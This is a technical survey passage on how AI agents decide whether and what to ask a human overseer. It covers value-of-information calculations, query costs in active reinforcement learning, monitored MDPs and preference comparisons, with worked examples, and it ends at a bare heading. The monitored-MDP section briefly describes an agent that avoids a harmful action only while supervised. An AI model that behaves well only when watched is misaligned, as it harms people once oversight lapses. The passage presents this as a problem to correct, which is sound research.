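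If the overseer takes time to reply, the agent also needs a plan for the meantime. Cohn and colleagues show that the best question depends on where the agent will be when the answer arrives, and that the best way to wait depends on what the answer might be. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies a related game in which the agent does not know its objective at first and a human communicates it later. The agent solves the game by maximising its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. When the answer is delayed, planning on the mean reward is no longer enough, because a move that looks good on average may prevent the agent from doing what it would want to do once it knew its objective.

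This method gives the right answer whenever the agent can carry it out, but the number of possible states of knowledge soon becomes unmanageable. A single yes-or-no unknown is easy to handle. The agent's belief is one number, which after n answers depends only on how many more "harmful" answers than "harmless" ones it has received, so there are n + 1 possibilities. Krueger and colleagues consider the next simplest problem, a choice among K actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent's belief about each action depends on how many ones and how many zeros it has seen by asking. Over n rounds, the number of combinations of these counts grows in proportion to n to the power 2K. They describe the exact solution as "completely prohibitive in practice". For two actions and 1,000 rounds there are about 42 billion combinations, and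 for six actions and 10,000 rounds, the size of one of their own test problems, there are about 2 × 10³⁹.

Those K actions are at least unrelated, so the agent can keep separate counts for each. An agent that generalises, for example by learning about paraphrase from a verdict on copying, needs a probability for every combination of verdicts. For 100 yes-or-no questions about the overseer's values, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Looking only a few steps ahead still takes a lot of computation. With 100 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, a plan five questions deep has 200⁵ = 320 billion branches, and the agent has to solve a Markov decision process at the end of each to find out what its new beliefs are worth.

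This type of task is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the situation (here, the true reward function) and has to plan on its beliefs about it. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) notes that the set of possible beliefs is uncountable, because probabilities vary continuously, and that the standard solution method is rarely practical. For robots that gather information with sensors, the paper gives conditions under which a myopic, or one-step, calculation yields upper and lower bounds on the optimal choice. Where the bounds meet, the agent has found that choice without planning ahead. The conditions require that the hidden states can be ordered from low to high and that the actions and observations respect this order. Distances to a target can be ordered this way, but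 rival accounts of what an overseer wants generally cannot, so an agent that asks about its reward will usually have to rely on approximations without this guarantee.

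## When to pay for an answer over a long run

One early approximation came from a related problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees every reward it earns, but it has to try an action to find out how good the action is. When it tries a poor action, it in effect gives up reward for information. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) gave the agent a way to compare the lost reward with what it might learn from a trial.

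### Trying an action to learn its value

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that stores a number, the Q-value, for each action in each state. This number estimates the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The Bayesian version stores a probability distribution over each Q-value instead.

1. It finds the actions with the highest and second-highest expected Q-values, a₁ and a₂.
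2. For each action a, it works out what it would gain by learning the true Q-value, q. If a is not a₁ and q turns out higher than the expected value of a₁, the agent switches to a and gains the difference. If a is a₁ and q turns out lower than the expected value of a₂, the agent switches to a₂ and again gains the difference. Otherwise it gains nothing.
3. It averages this gain over the distribution of q to get VPI(s, a), the value of perfect information about the action.
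4. It takes the action with the highest sum of expected Q-value and VPI(s, a).

Suppose the agent is sure that its best action is worth 10, and expects 8 from an alternative that is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. Learning the alternative's true value would gain the agent 2 half the time, so VPI is 1. The alternative scores 8 + 1 = 9, which is less than 10, so the agent doesn't try it. If the alternative is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, VPI is 3 and the score is 11, so the agent tries it. The trial loses 2 on average and gives information worth up to 3, though possibly less because, as Dearden, Friedman and Russell acknowledge, a single trial does not reveal the true value.

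The tests used small tasks, including a maze with 264 states in which the agent collects flags. Over the first 20,000 steps in the maze, the best version of the method earned an average of 818, while the best of the four rival methods earned 269. In a short chain of states designed to trap the agent with small rewards, a rival that adds a bonus for uncertainty earned more over the first 1,000 steps (2,344 to 1,875). The method is also not guaranteed to find the best policy, because the agent may stop trying an action whose VPI is low.

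*Model Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) applied the same idea to an agent that keeps a probability distribution over models of its whole environment. Such an agent can calculate how any piece of information would affect its plans, including information it gets by asking.

### Expected Myopic Gain

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, replace the trial with a question to a human operator. Their algorithm, EMG, takes as input the agent's current state, its probability distribution over possible Markov decision processes, a list of permitted questions and the cost of each. For each question, the agent

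1. draws a possible reply, using its current probabilities;
2. updates its beliefs as if the operator had given that reply, and finds the best policy under the new beliefs;
3. calculates how much more long-run reward the new policy would earn than the old one, judging both by the new beliefs;
4. repeats this for many possible replies, averages the gains and subtracts the query cost.

It then asks the question with the highest net gain, or none if no net gain is positive.

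Judging both policies by the new beliefs matters when a reply brings bad news. If the operator reveals that a region is full of hazards, the reply helps the agent avoid them but also lowers the reward it expects, so a comparison with its earlier expectations would record a loss. Averaged over all possible replies, both comparisons equal the EVSI from the previous section, but only the comparison under the new beliefs shows that no single reply makes the agent's plan worse, as judged by those beliefs.

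EMG chooses the optimal question if the agent can ask exactly one question, in its present state, and after the reply commits to a policy that it never revises. Cohn and colleagues tested EMG on a grid of nine cells. When the question was about a cell's reward, EMG's choice raised the agent's long-run reward by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for a random question and 1.34 for the best fixed question, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight.

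They then violated the conditions. In a small tree-shaped task, EMG estimated the value of its question at 0.0212. The question added only 0.0164 when the agent later received one further, unexpected random answer, and 0.0121 when it received two. At a query cost of 0.015, the agent would have asked the question in the two-answer case even though it was worth less than the cost. Asking several questions in sequence did less damage than one might expect. In the grid, two reward questions chosen by EMG were worth 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair, because the agent could choose the second question after seeing the first reply.

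The agent can also benefit from postponing a question until a reply could change its next action. In the grid, waiting raised the value of a question about how the agent's movements work from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent could first see where it ended up. The value of reward questions stayed at 1.23, because the agent needed to know about the rewards before it chose a route.

Each possible reply needs a new plan, which takes a lot of computation in large tasks. Cohn and colleagues built a planner for delayed replies that repeats a one-question calculation whenever a reply arrives. To reduce computation, it groups beliefs that imply similar mean rewards and solves for each group once.

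### Paying to see each reward

An agent that asks only a handful of questions can reasonably treat each one as its last. Over thousands of steps, deciding when to stop asking matters more. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. At some point, another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but standard algorithms don't take that cost into account.

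Krueger and colleagues had provided one in work first presented at a workshop in 2016. At every step, their agent chooses an action and whether to pay c to see the reward. Unseen rewards still count towards its total. They assume that the agent sees a reward immediately if it pays, and that it can ask only about its current action. The second assumption rules out much of what Saunders wanted, because the agent has to perform a harmful action to learn that it is harmful. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent whose representation of the situation captured everything important could ask about past or hypothetical actions, but they leave that case to later work.

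The analysis starts with the repeated choice among K actions from the previous section, a bandit problem, over n rounds. The optimal agent asks in every round up to some point and then never again. If it skips a question, it enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use an answer, so a question that was not worth asking before cannot be worth asking now.

The usual measure of failure in bandit problems is regret, which is the reward the agent loses by not choosing the best option from the start, plus any query costs. Even a good algorithm's regret grows with the number of rounds, n, and it grows faster when observing a reward incurs a query cost. The argument below gives both growth rates up to constant factors.

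Rewards are noisy, so an agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two options whose mean rewards differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit problem, each trial of the worse option loses only Δ, so finding out which is better loses about 1/Δ in total. An agent that never finds out may lose nΔ over n rounds. Regret is largest when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, where it is about n^(1/2).

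When each observation costs c, however small the gap Δ, identifying the better action costs about c/Δ². Taking the worse action in all n rounds loses nΔ. These two amounts are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is then about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). With c = 1 and a million rounds, this gap is 0.01, and the agent has to pay for about 10,000 observations to detect it. The worst-case regret is therefore about 10,000, compared with 1,000 in the ordinary problem.

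These are worst cases over all possible gaps. They describe how fast regret grows, and a constant query cost does not affect that rate. A developer who runs an agent for 10,000 rounds needs to know how its behaviour should change when a question costs 50 instead of 2, but can't work that out from the growth rate.

### Why the usual methods of exploration never ask

Ordinary agents have good methods for deciding what to try. An optimistic agent adds a bonus to each uncertain reward and plans as though the inflated rewards were true. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one complete set of rewards from the posterior and plans as though that set were true. Both methods lead the agent to try uncertain actions. An ordinary agent then sees the resulting reward and corrects its beliefs.

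An agent can't work out when to pay by planning as if it knew the rewards, or by using standard Q-learning. As Schulze and Evans explain, an agent that plans as if it knew the rewards never asks, because it has no reason to pay to see one. With Q-learning, asking always subtracts the query cost c from what the agent earns for an action, so it learns to avoid asking about any action, even those it needs to observe many times.

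The agent can still use these methods to choose actions, but it needs a separate rule for deciding whether to observe its reward. Krueger and colleagues propose several such rules.

### Rules for deciding when to stop

For bandit problems, they propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. A single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so the heuristic prices a whole run of observations together. It estimates m, the number of consecutive observations needed to bring the runner-up's estimated mean level with the leader's. If the agent has seen an option's reward T times, and its estimated mean is D below the leader's, the estimate is 2((T + 1)D)², rounded up, for whichever option gives the smallest figure. The agent pays if

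c × m < α × (expected regret from committing to the leader now),

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. Suppose the agent has seen the runner-up nine times, the gap is 0.2, c is 2 and α is 1. Then m = 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8, and changing the agent's mind would cost about 16. If the agent expects to lose 0.01 a round by committing now, it should pay while 5,000 rounds remain, since the expected regret is 50, and stop when 1,000 remain, since the expected regret is then only 10.

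Over 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best rival method, but it did reasonably well at both costs. Two of the rivals ignored the cost and sometimes performed poorly as a result. The heuristic was also not very sensitive to α.

In tasks with many states, the simplest strategy is to pay to see the reward the first N times the agent takes each action in each state. The difficulty is choosing N. Simulated query rollouts do this by drawing possible environments from the agent's posterior, playing out the whole run in each with every candidate N, and picking the N that earns the most after query costs. Each simulation covers every episode of the run, so the agent can compare only a few candidates. A faster version assumes that the agent can learn a reward by asking, without first reaching the state. The agent can repeat this version at the start of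 each episode to adjust N to the time remaining.

Using a single N wastes questions on states that every policy visits. Krueger and colleagues therefore also estimate the value of information separately for each action in each state, in two ways. The greedy estimate compares the current agent with the same agent after learning the reward for that action in that state. The omniscient estimate compares an agent that knows every reward except that one with one that knows them all.

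The greedy and omniscient estimates can disagree about whether to ask at all. Suppose the agent can take a safe route worth 1.2, or a risky route through two states that each give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Learning that one state gives +1 raises the risky route's expected reward only to 1, so the agent stays on the safe route. The greedy value of asking about either state is therefore zero, and a greedy agent asks about neither. The omniscient estimate values each answer as if the other reward were already known. If both rewards are +1, learning the remaining one moves the agent to a route worth 2, a gain of 0.8. Both are +1 a quarter of the time, so each reward has an omniscient value of 0.2. That is enough to start the agent asking, but the two values count the same gain twice, because knowing both rewards is worth only 0.2 in total.

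Either estimate then determines how many times the agent pays to see the reward of action a in state s:

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left and k controls how eager the agent is to ask. If knowing a reward is worth 0.02 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain, c is 10 and k is 1, then N = 4,096 × 0.02 / 10, or about 8 questions. At c = 1 it would be about 82.

With k = 1, the rule lets the agent spend N × c, or about 82 units, on questions about a reward. The agent estimates that perfect knowledge of that reward would be worth the same amount over the 4,096 episodes. A weakness of the rule is therefore that an agent that spent the whole allowance could at best break even. The agent may stop earlier, because it recalculates N as it learns and the allowance shrinks as its uncertainty falls. Eight questions would also leave some uncertainty. Under the beliefs that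 Krueger and colleagues gave their agent, eight observations reduce the standard deviation of a reward estimate from 1 to about 0.33.

### What happened when agents used the rules

Krueger and colleagues compared the methods over 4,096 episodes at query costs of 1 and 10. One environment, the long-Y, is a corridor of states that forks at the end. The agent cannot avoid the corridor, so it should ask only about the two states after the fork. The value-of-information methods did better there than the baselines because they did not incur query costs for the corridor. The baselines asked about every state alike, even though the researchers had tuned them by hand on earlier experiments.

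In the second environment, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, the fast version of simulated rollouts did better. The value-of-information methods earned more reward before query costs, but they asked so many questions that their net reward was lower. A four-by-four grid gave similar results. The researchers had set k to 1, so the break-even problem may explain some of the excess questions, and they suggest that a smaller k might help.

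With the value-of-information methods, the agent also asked relatively little in the early episodes, when an answer would have been useful for longest. It estimated the value of learning each reward from a single environment drawn from its posterior. If a reward affects the best policy in only one in ten of the environments the agent considers possible, a single draw will put the value of learning that reward at zero nine times out of ten, and the agent will not ask. Drawing more environments would reduce the problem.

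The agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain when questions cost 10. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's somewhat over-optimistic initial beliefs about rewards. A good result for an agent that never asks may therefore show only that its initial beliefs suited the task. They also warn against treating these experiments as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms.

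### Simulating what a question will earn back

Schulze and Evans tackled the planning problem more directly. Their agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. It simulates many possible futures, including the answers it might receive, and extends the promising ones. With unlimited simulations, the search converges on the optimal plan over beliefs.

BAMCP, an existing algorithm of this type, asked far too little when run with a realistic number of simulations. Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle. Beyond its search tree, the agent simulates its own behaviour with a simple policy, which learns only from rewards the agent has asked to see. If the agent has asked little, this policy is close to random. A random policy does not use the answers it gets, so in the simulations a question appears to cost c and gain nothing. The agent therefore does not ask,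 and the policy does not improve.

Their own algorithm, BAMCP++, avoids this circularity by letting the simulated agent learn from simulated answers. They tested it on two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, at a query cost of 0.5. With 30 rounds, the optimal agent always asks in the first few. BAMCP almost never did, while BAMCP++ came close to the best achievable reward on runs of more than 15 rounds. On a run of exactly 15 rounds, BAMCP++ wrongly estimated that not asking was better in the first round, even with 100,000 simulations. Asking is worth the query cost only if the agent plays almost perfectly afterwards, and in most simulated futures it does not.

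On 25 randomly generated tasks with five states each, BAMCP++ earned an average of 60.2. The rule of paying for the first N observations earned 55.7, and a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic earned 48.5. The first-N rule did better on longer runs, earning 42.9 to BAMCP++'s 32.9 in a ten-state task lasting 250 steps. BAMCP++ had far more possible futures to consider with the same number of simulations, while the first-N rule had more time to benefit from its early questions. Schulze and Evans point out that their tasks suited the first-N rule because all the rewards were about equally noisy. Where some rewards vary much more than others, a fixed N would be too small for some and too large for others.

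### Asking for advice

All these agents store their beliefs about each state separately, which is impossible in a task with millions of states. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, uses a neural network instead. The agent can ask a teacher for advice in any state at a fixed cost. The VOE/Q algorithm treats asking as one more action and uses the value of information to choose between it and the ordinary ones, so the decision depends on the query cost. In a maze and in the Atari game Freeway, VOE/Q outperformed the baselines, and with access to the teacher it earned more in total than standard reinforcement learning alone. The thesis has not been peer reviewed, and its teacher gives advice rather than rewards. A recommended action helps the agent in that state, but the agent may still not know what was wrong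 with the alternatives.

### Rewards that are sometimes invisible

Assuming that the agent can see any reward for a fixed price is also a simplification. An overseer may be asleep, or may be able to see only one room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by adding a second process, the monitor, alongside the environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. The agent tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, whether it sees them or not.

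Krueger's problem is the case in which the monitor offers two actions: asking, with a monitor reward of −c, and not asking, with a monitor reward of 0. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning is the case in which the monitor always shows the reward. In tasks between these two cases, the agent has to act before it can see rewards. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it has to walk to a button and press it before rewards become visible. The value of pressing the button then depends on all the rewards the agent will see afterwards, so the agent cannot value each observation separately.

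*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. If a harmful action earns a visible reward of −20 under supervision and no visible reward otherwise, an agent that treats missing rewards as zero learns to avoid the action only while supervised. Parisi and colleagues proposed that the agent instead learn a reward model from the rewards it does see and use it to estimate the missing ones.

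That solution needs the agent to see each kind of reward at least sometimes, and optimism does not ensure that it will. According to *Beyond Optimism*, an optimistic agent can stop exploring while it is still uncertain about rewards it has not observed. The paper proposes a different exploration strategy and proves that it converges to an optimal policy even when some rewards are not always observable. If a reward can never be observed, the agent needs a rule for what to assume. An optimistic agent would keep choosing an action with such a reward forever, because no observation would lower its high estimate. The 2025 work on model-based exploration has the agent assume the worst instead and avoid the action. This protects the agent from harms it can never observe, but it also makes the agent give up harmless actions whose results it cannot see.

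### Language models that calculate whether to ask

An assistant told to "book a flight to London" does not know the user's budget or preferred departure time. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model calculates whether to ask or act. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each reply is and how that reply would change its probabilities. The agent then asks the question whose EVSI exceeds the query cost by the most, or acts if no question's EVSI exceeds that cost. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, which keeps the number of possible replies small.

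The experiments covered four domains and used two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the animal version of Twenty Questions, a correct guess among 100 animals earned a reward of 1. In the medical version, which used records of real conversations between doctors and patients, a correct diagnosis among 15 diseases earned 10. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. It did not know the user's reward function over eight features, such as price and number of stops. The last task was an online shop in which the researchers had removed details from the customers' requests.

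Dong and colleagues compared their agent with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, following an instruction to ask when necessary, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that the calculation matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The scores below are for Gemini on the two guessing games combined, after query costs.

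| Query cost | Best alternative after tuning | Its score | Score of the calculating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The calculating agent only needs to know the cost, whereas the best alternative changes with the cost and someone has to find it by testing. This is an advantage at the three lower costs. At the two higher ones, the calculating agent lost, and at 0.20 it would have done better never to ask.

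An agent that follows this rule with accurate probabilities cannot do worse on average than one that never asks, so unless the negative score in the last result is due to chance, the model must have overestimated what the answers were worth. The questions were also inexpensive relative to the reward. Four yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities can identify one of 15 diseases, at a total cost of 0.80 for a reward of 10. Real patients' answers are less clear than that, and Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. They also supplied the candidate questions, so the experiments do not show whether a model could think of the right question itself.

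The animal game shows the effect of myopia. If 100 animals are equally likely, any first yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01, which does not exceed even the lowest query cost in the table. A myopic agent that calculated exactly would guess immediately and almost always be wrong, although seven good questions would identify the animal at a total query cost of 0.07. A language model using the myopic rule asks a first question only if its stated probabilities are uneven, or wrong in a way that makes the question appear worth asking.

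### Language models trained to ask

Alternatively, developers can train a language model to ask at the right times by giving it a reward for the whole conversation and making questions reduce that reward. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses discounting, which shrinks the final reward with every step of the conversation, so the agent has a reason not to ask indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, three questions would reduce a final reward of 1 to 0.73.

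*IntentRL* (2026) trains a model to find out what a user wants before it begins a long research task. In the second stage, the model questions a simulated user who has a list of hidden intentions. A question scores higher the closer its meaning is to an intention on the list. In the first stage, the model had repeated itself, asked irrelevant questions and responded rigidly to feedback, so the second stage adds penalties for repeated, insignificant and off-topic questions. It also gives a full format score for asking one question at a time, half for two and zero for more.

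A model trained in this way learns which situations usually call for a question, given the penalty for asking used in training, rather than calculating what an answer is worth. If the user's time becomes more valuable, a calculating agent needs only a new value of c, while the trained model needs retraining unless its training covered a range of penalties. Dong and colleagues add that this kind of training often suits only one task and requires a carefully designed simulation. However, the trained model does not have to state accurate probabilities, and it can learn to ask questions that are useful only in combination. In the animal game, seven questions followed by a correct guess earn more reward than an immediate wrong guess, so training can reinforce the whole sequence even though the first question is worth almost nothing by itself.

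Q-learning failed to learn to ask in Krueger's problem because its state representation did not include what it had found out. A conversational model has the earlier answers in its context, so it can act on them, and training can reward it for the result. But this works only if the result affects the reward. The simulated user in *IntentRL* has the list of intentions, so a good question earns a higher score immediately. In the plagiarism case, each question would carry a penalty and almost never raise the score, so training would teach the model to stop asking.

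## Which question to ask

Krueger's agents could ask only to see the reward of their current action, at a penalty, and Dong's language model chose from questions the researchers supplied. An agent that can ask about anything has far more possible questions than it can practically ask. If it picks badly, it may learn a lot about its reward and still act exactly as it would have without asking.

### Scores and comparisons

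A query can ask for the score of one state, for the total score of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), or for a comparison of two trajectories. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, treat all three as versions of one query. If the overseer replies with a number, the answer is

y = c₁r(s₁) + … + c_N r(s_N) + noise,

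where r(s) is the reward of state s and the c's are weights. A question about a single state has one weight, equal to 1. For a trajectory, each state's weight is the number of times the trajectory visits it. For a comparison, the agent subtracts the second trajectory's weights from the first's. If the agent's beliefs about the rewards are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and so is the noise, the posterior is Gaussian too, and the agent can calculate it exactly.

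The three queries leave the agent uncertain about different things. Suppose it treats the rewards of two states, r₁ and r₂, as independent, each with variance 1. The table shows the variance that remains after one noiseless answer.

| Query | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ + r₂ | r₁ − r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| What is state 1 worth? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What is a trajectory through both worth? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
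| How much better is state 1 than state 2? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Which of the two is better? | 0.68 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.73 |

The agent learns the combined value of the two states from the trajectory's score, but not which of them contributed more. A comparison shows which is better without showing whether either is good, so an agent deciding whether to act or abstain gains little from comparing two ways of acting. It has to include abstaining as one of the options.

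Most work with human overseers uses the question in the last row. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the usual reason, which is that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and do it more reliably. People still make mistakes, and the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that they make more of them when the options are close. If the trajectories are worth G₁ and G₂, the overseer prefers the first with probability

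1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

The probability of choosing the first option is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when the first is better by 2, and over 99% when it is better by 5. The agent uses this formula to calculate the probability of the answer under each possible reward function, then updates by Bayes' rule.

### An uncertain reward that does not matter

Suppose a delivery robot can take a north road, a south road or a shortcut through a swamp. Both roads cross the same bridge. The robot knows that the south road is worth 5, not counting the bridge, but is unsure of the other rewards. In each row of the table, the possible rewards are equally likely.

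| Place | Possible rewards | Variance | Information in a perfect answer | Worth of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamp | −80, −60, −40, −20 | 500 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Bridge | 0, 10 | 25 | 1 bit | 0 |
| North road | 4, 8 | 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 |

If the robot asks nothing, it takes the north road, which is worth 5 + 6 = 11 on average, against 10 for the south road. A robot that tries to reduce its uncertainty everywhere, or to maximise the information it gains about its rewards, will ask about the swamp, whose reward has by far the largest variance. The answer is worthless, because the swamp is a worse route than either road even at −20. Asking about the bridge is also useless, since the robot will cross it on either road. Only a question about the north road, the least uncertain of the three rewards, can change the route. Half the time the answer is 4, and the robot switches to the south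 road and gains 1, so the question is worth 0.5.

The robot would have picked the right question if it had measured information gain about which route is best instead of about its rewards. The answer about the north road determines which route is best, and the answers about the swamp and the bridge don't affect it.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), a method by Lindner and colleagues, builds on this idea with two changes. First, the agent keeps a short list of candidate policies, because there are far too many possible policies to keep a probability for each. Second, it asks about the difference in what the candidates earn, because identifying the best policy hardly matters when the leading candidates earn nearly the same.

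1. The agent draws several complete reward functions from its posterior and finds a good policy for each. These are its plausibly optimal policies.
2. For every pair of them, it calculates how uncertain it is about the difference in their expected returns (the total reward each would earn), and picks the pair with the most uncertain difference.
3. It asks the question whose answer should give it the most information about that difference.
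4. It updates its posterior and, from time to time, its list of policies. Then it repeats the process.
5. When it has no questions left, it trains a final policy on its average estimate of the reward.

With Gaussian beliefs, the agent can do the second and third steps exactly. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards of all states, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. Let d be the list of differences between the two policies' visits, and Σ the table of variances and covariances of the rewards. The variance of the difference in return is then dᵀΣd. A question with weights c and noise variance σ² reduces it by

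(dᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σ²),

and the agent asks the question with the largest reduction.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The robot has only four moves, and two policies are plausibly optimal. Both collect a cherry and miss a pear, but one also collects an apple and the other some corn. The entries of d for the cherry and the pear are zero, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn, and needs two questions instead of four. If each reward has a variance of 1, the difference between the policies' returns has a variance of 2, and a noiseless score for the apple removes half of it. A single question about how much better the apple is than the corn would remove all of it.

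In the experiments, a program answered the questions using a reward function that the agent could not see. IDRL's advantage was clearest in two tasks where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions about clips of movement, the swimming robot trained with IDRL fell short of the best achievable return by 2.4. The shortfall was 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with questions that maximised information about the reward as a whole. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Maximising information about the whole reward was no better here than choosing at random. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, while IDRL began with clips near the starting point and asked about clips further along as the robot learned to move. The policy trained on IDRL's final reward model was much better, though the model was not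 necessarily more accurate overall.

The savings were smaller in other experiments. In a driving simulation, IDRL only slightly outperformed plain information gain. Lindner and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on eight standard robot-control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons in each. It learned faster on average, but did worse than random questions in a few tasks. It also needs much more computation because it keeps training its candidate policies. The swimming task took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. When the agent trained its candidates only once, at the start, the time fell to about 20 hours and the shortfall rose to 7.6, which was still smaller than with random questions.

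Because the questions concern differences between policies in one environment, the resulting reward model may work poorly in another. If a flood closed both roads in the delivery example, the robot would need information about the swamp that it never asked for.

IDRL can also miss the most valuable question in the environment it was trained for. It ranks questions by how much information they give about the difference between two policies, but an answer can reveal a lot about that difference without changing which policy the agent chooses. Suppose an agent can write either a plain essay or one that imitates a famous critic. Depending on the overseer's taste, the imitation is worth either 2 or 18 more than the plain essay, with equal probability. There is also a 5% chance that the overseer considers it plagiarism, which would subtract 12. On average, the imitation is worth 9.4 more.

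- Asking about taste would remove 90% of the variance in the difference. But even if the answer is 2, the imitation stays ahead by 1.4 on average, so the answer is worth nothing by itself.
- Asking about plagiarism would remove only 10% of the variance. If the answer is "yes", the imitation is behind by 2 on average and the agent writes the plain essay. This happens 5% of the time, so the answer is worth 0.1.

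An agent that followed IDRL's third step would ask about taste. The answer could be useful if the agent can ask again, because a reply of 2 raises the value of the plagiarism question to 0.5. If the agent can ask only one question, taste is the wrong choice. This mistake is more likely when a harm is improbable, because a small probability adds little to the variance unless the harm is very large.

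### Calculating what a comparison is worth

The agent can avoid this mistake by calculating how much each question would improve its choice, but this takes a lot of computation. Expected Myopic Gain, described in the previous section, needs a new plan for every possible reply to every candidate question. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) does most of the planning beforehand.

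They first train a robot on a library of tasks, each with its own reward function, and store the Q-values for every task. In use, the robot does not know which task its user has in mind, so it keeps a probability for each one and takes the action with the highest average Q-value. It can also show the user two actions and ask which is better. For each candidate pair it predicts the possible replies and how each would change the probabilities of the tasks. No new planning is needed, because the robot only has to reweight the stored Q-values. In state s, a question about actions a₁ and a₂ is worth

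EVOI(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(y) max over a of E[Q(s, a) | y] − max over a of E[Q(s, a)],

with the sum running over the two replies y. This expected value of information is the EVSI of the earlier sections applied to a comparison. The robot asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold c.

In one of their driving scenes, a car is stuck behind a slower one and can either slow down or overtake on the right. Suppose overtaking is worth 8 to an impatient driver and 2 to a cautious one, slowing down is worth 6 to both, and the two types are equally likely. Without asking, the car's best choice is to slow down, which is worth 6. If drivers answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula, an impatient one says "overtake" 88% of the time and a cautious one 2% of the time. After that answer, the probability that the driver is impatient is 98%, and the expected value of overtaking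 is 7.88. The car gets that answer 45% of the time and otherwise still slows down, so asking raises the expected value by 0.84. A perfect answer would raise it by 1.

The formula printed in the paper averages the best Q-value for each task, instead of finding the action with the best average Q-value. Every question would then be worth zero, whatever the probabilities. In the driving scene, for example, the value is 7 before the question and 7 on average after it. The printed formula is presumably a slip, because the robots in the experiments did ask questions and the text describes the rule given here.

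Myers and colleagues identify two errors that remain even with the right formula. The calculation is myopic, which leads it to underestimate the value of the future. It also averages Q-values that each assume the robot knows its task from the next step on, which leads it to overestimate that value. They argue that the errors partly cancel, because the robot will probably ask again if the tasks require different actions later on.

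Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people, each of whom supervised a simulated car on a motorway. It asked 8.2 questions on average and missed the person's preferred speed by 7.9%. A method that asked whenever its Q-values were most uncertain needed 10.3 questions and missed by 14.7%. Participants agreed more strongly that the value-based car asked at the important moments (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the uncertainty-based car). The value-based car also scored higher on their other ratings, but those differences were not statistically significant. In simulated mazes, the uncertainty-based method did worse than asking at random. The researchers suggest that its questions had little to do with where the routes to different goals diverge.

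The method depends on its library of stored tasks. If a driver's preferences resemble none of them, the robot will settle on whichever task fits the answers best, and may become confident in the wrong one. Myers and colleagues also tuned the threshold until the robot asked about as many questions as they wanted, so it doesn't represent a real query cost.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

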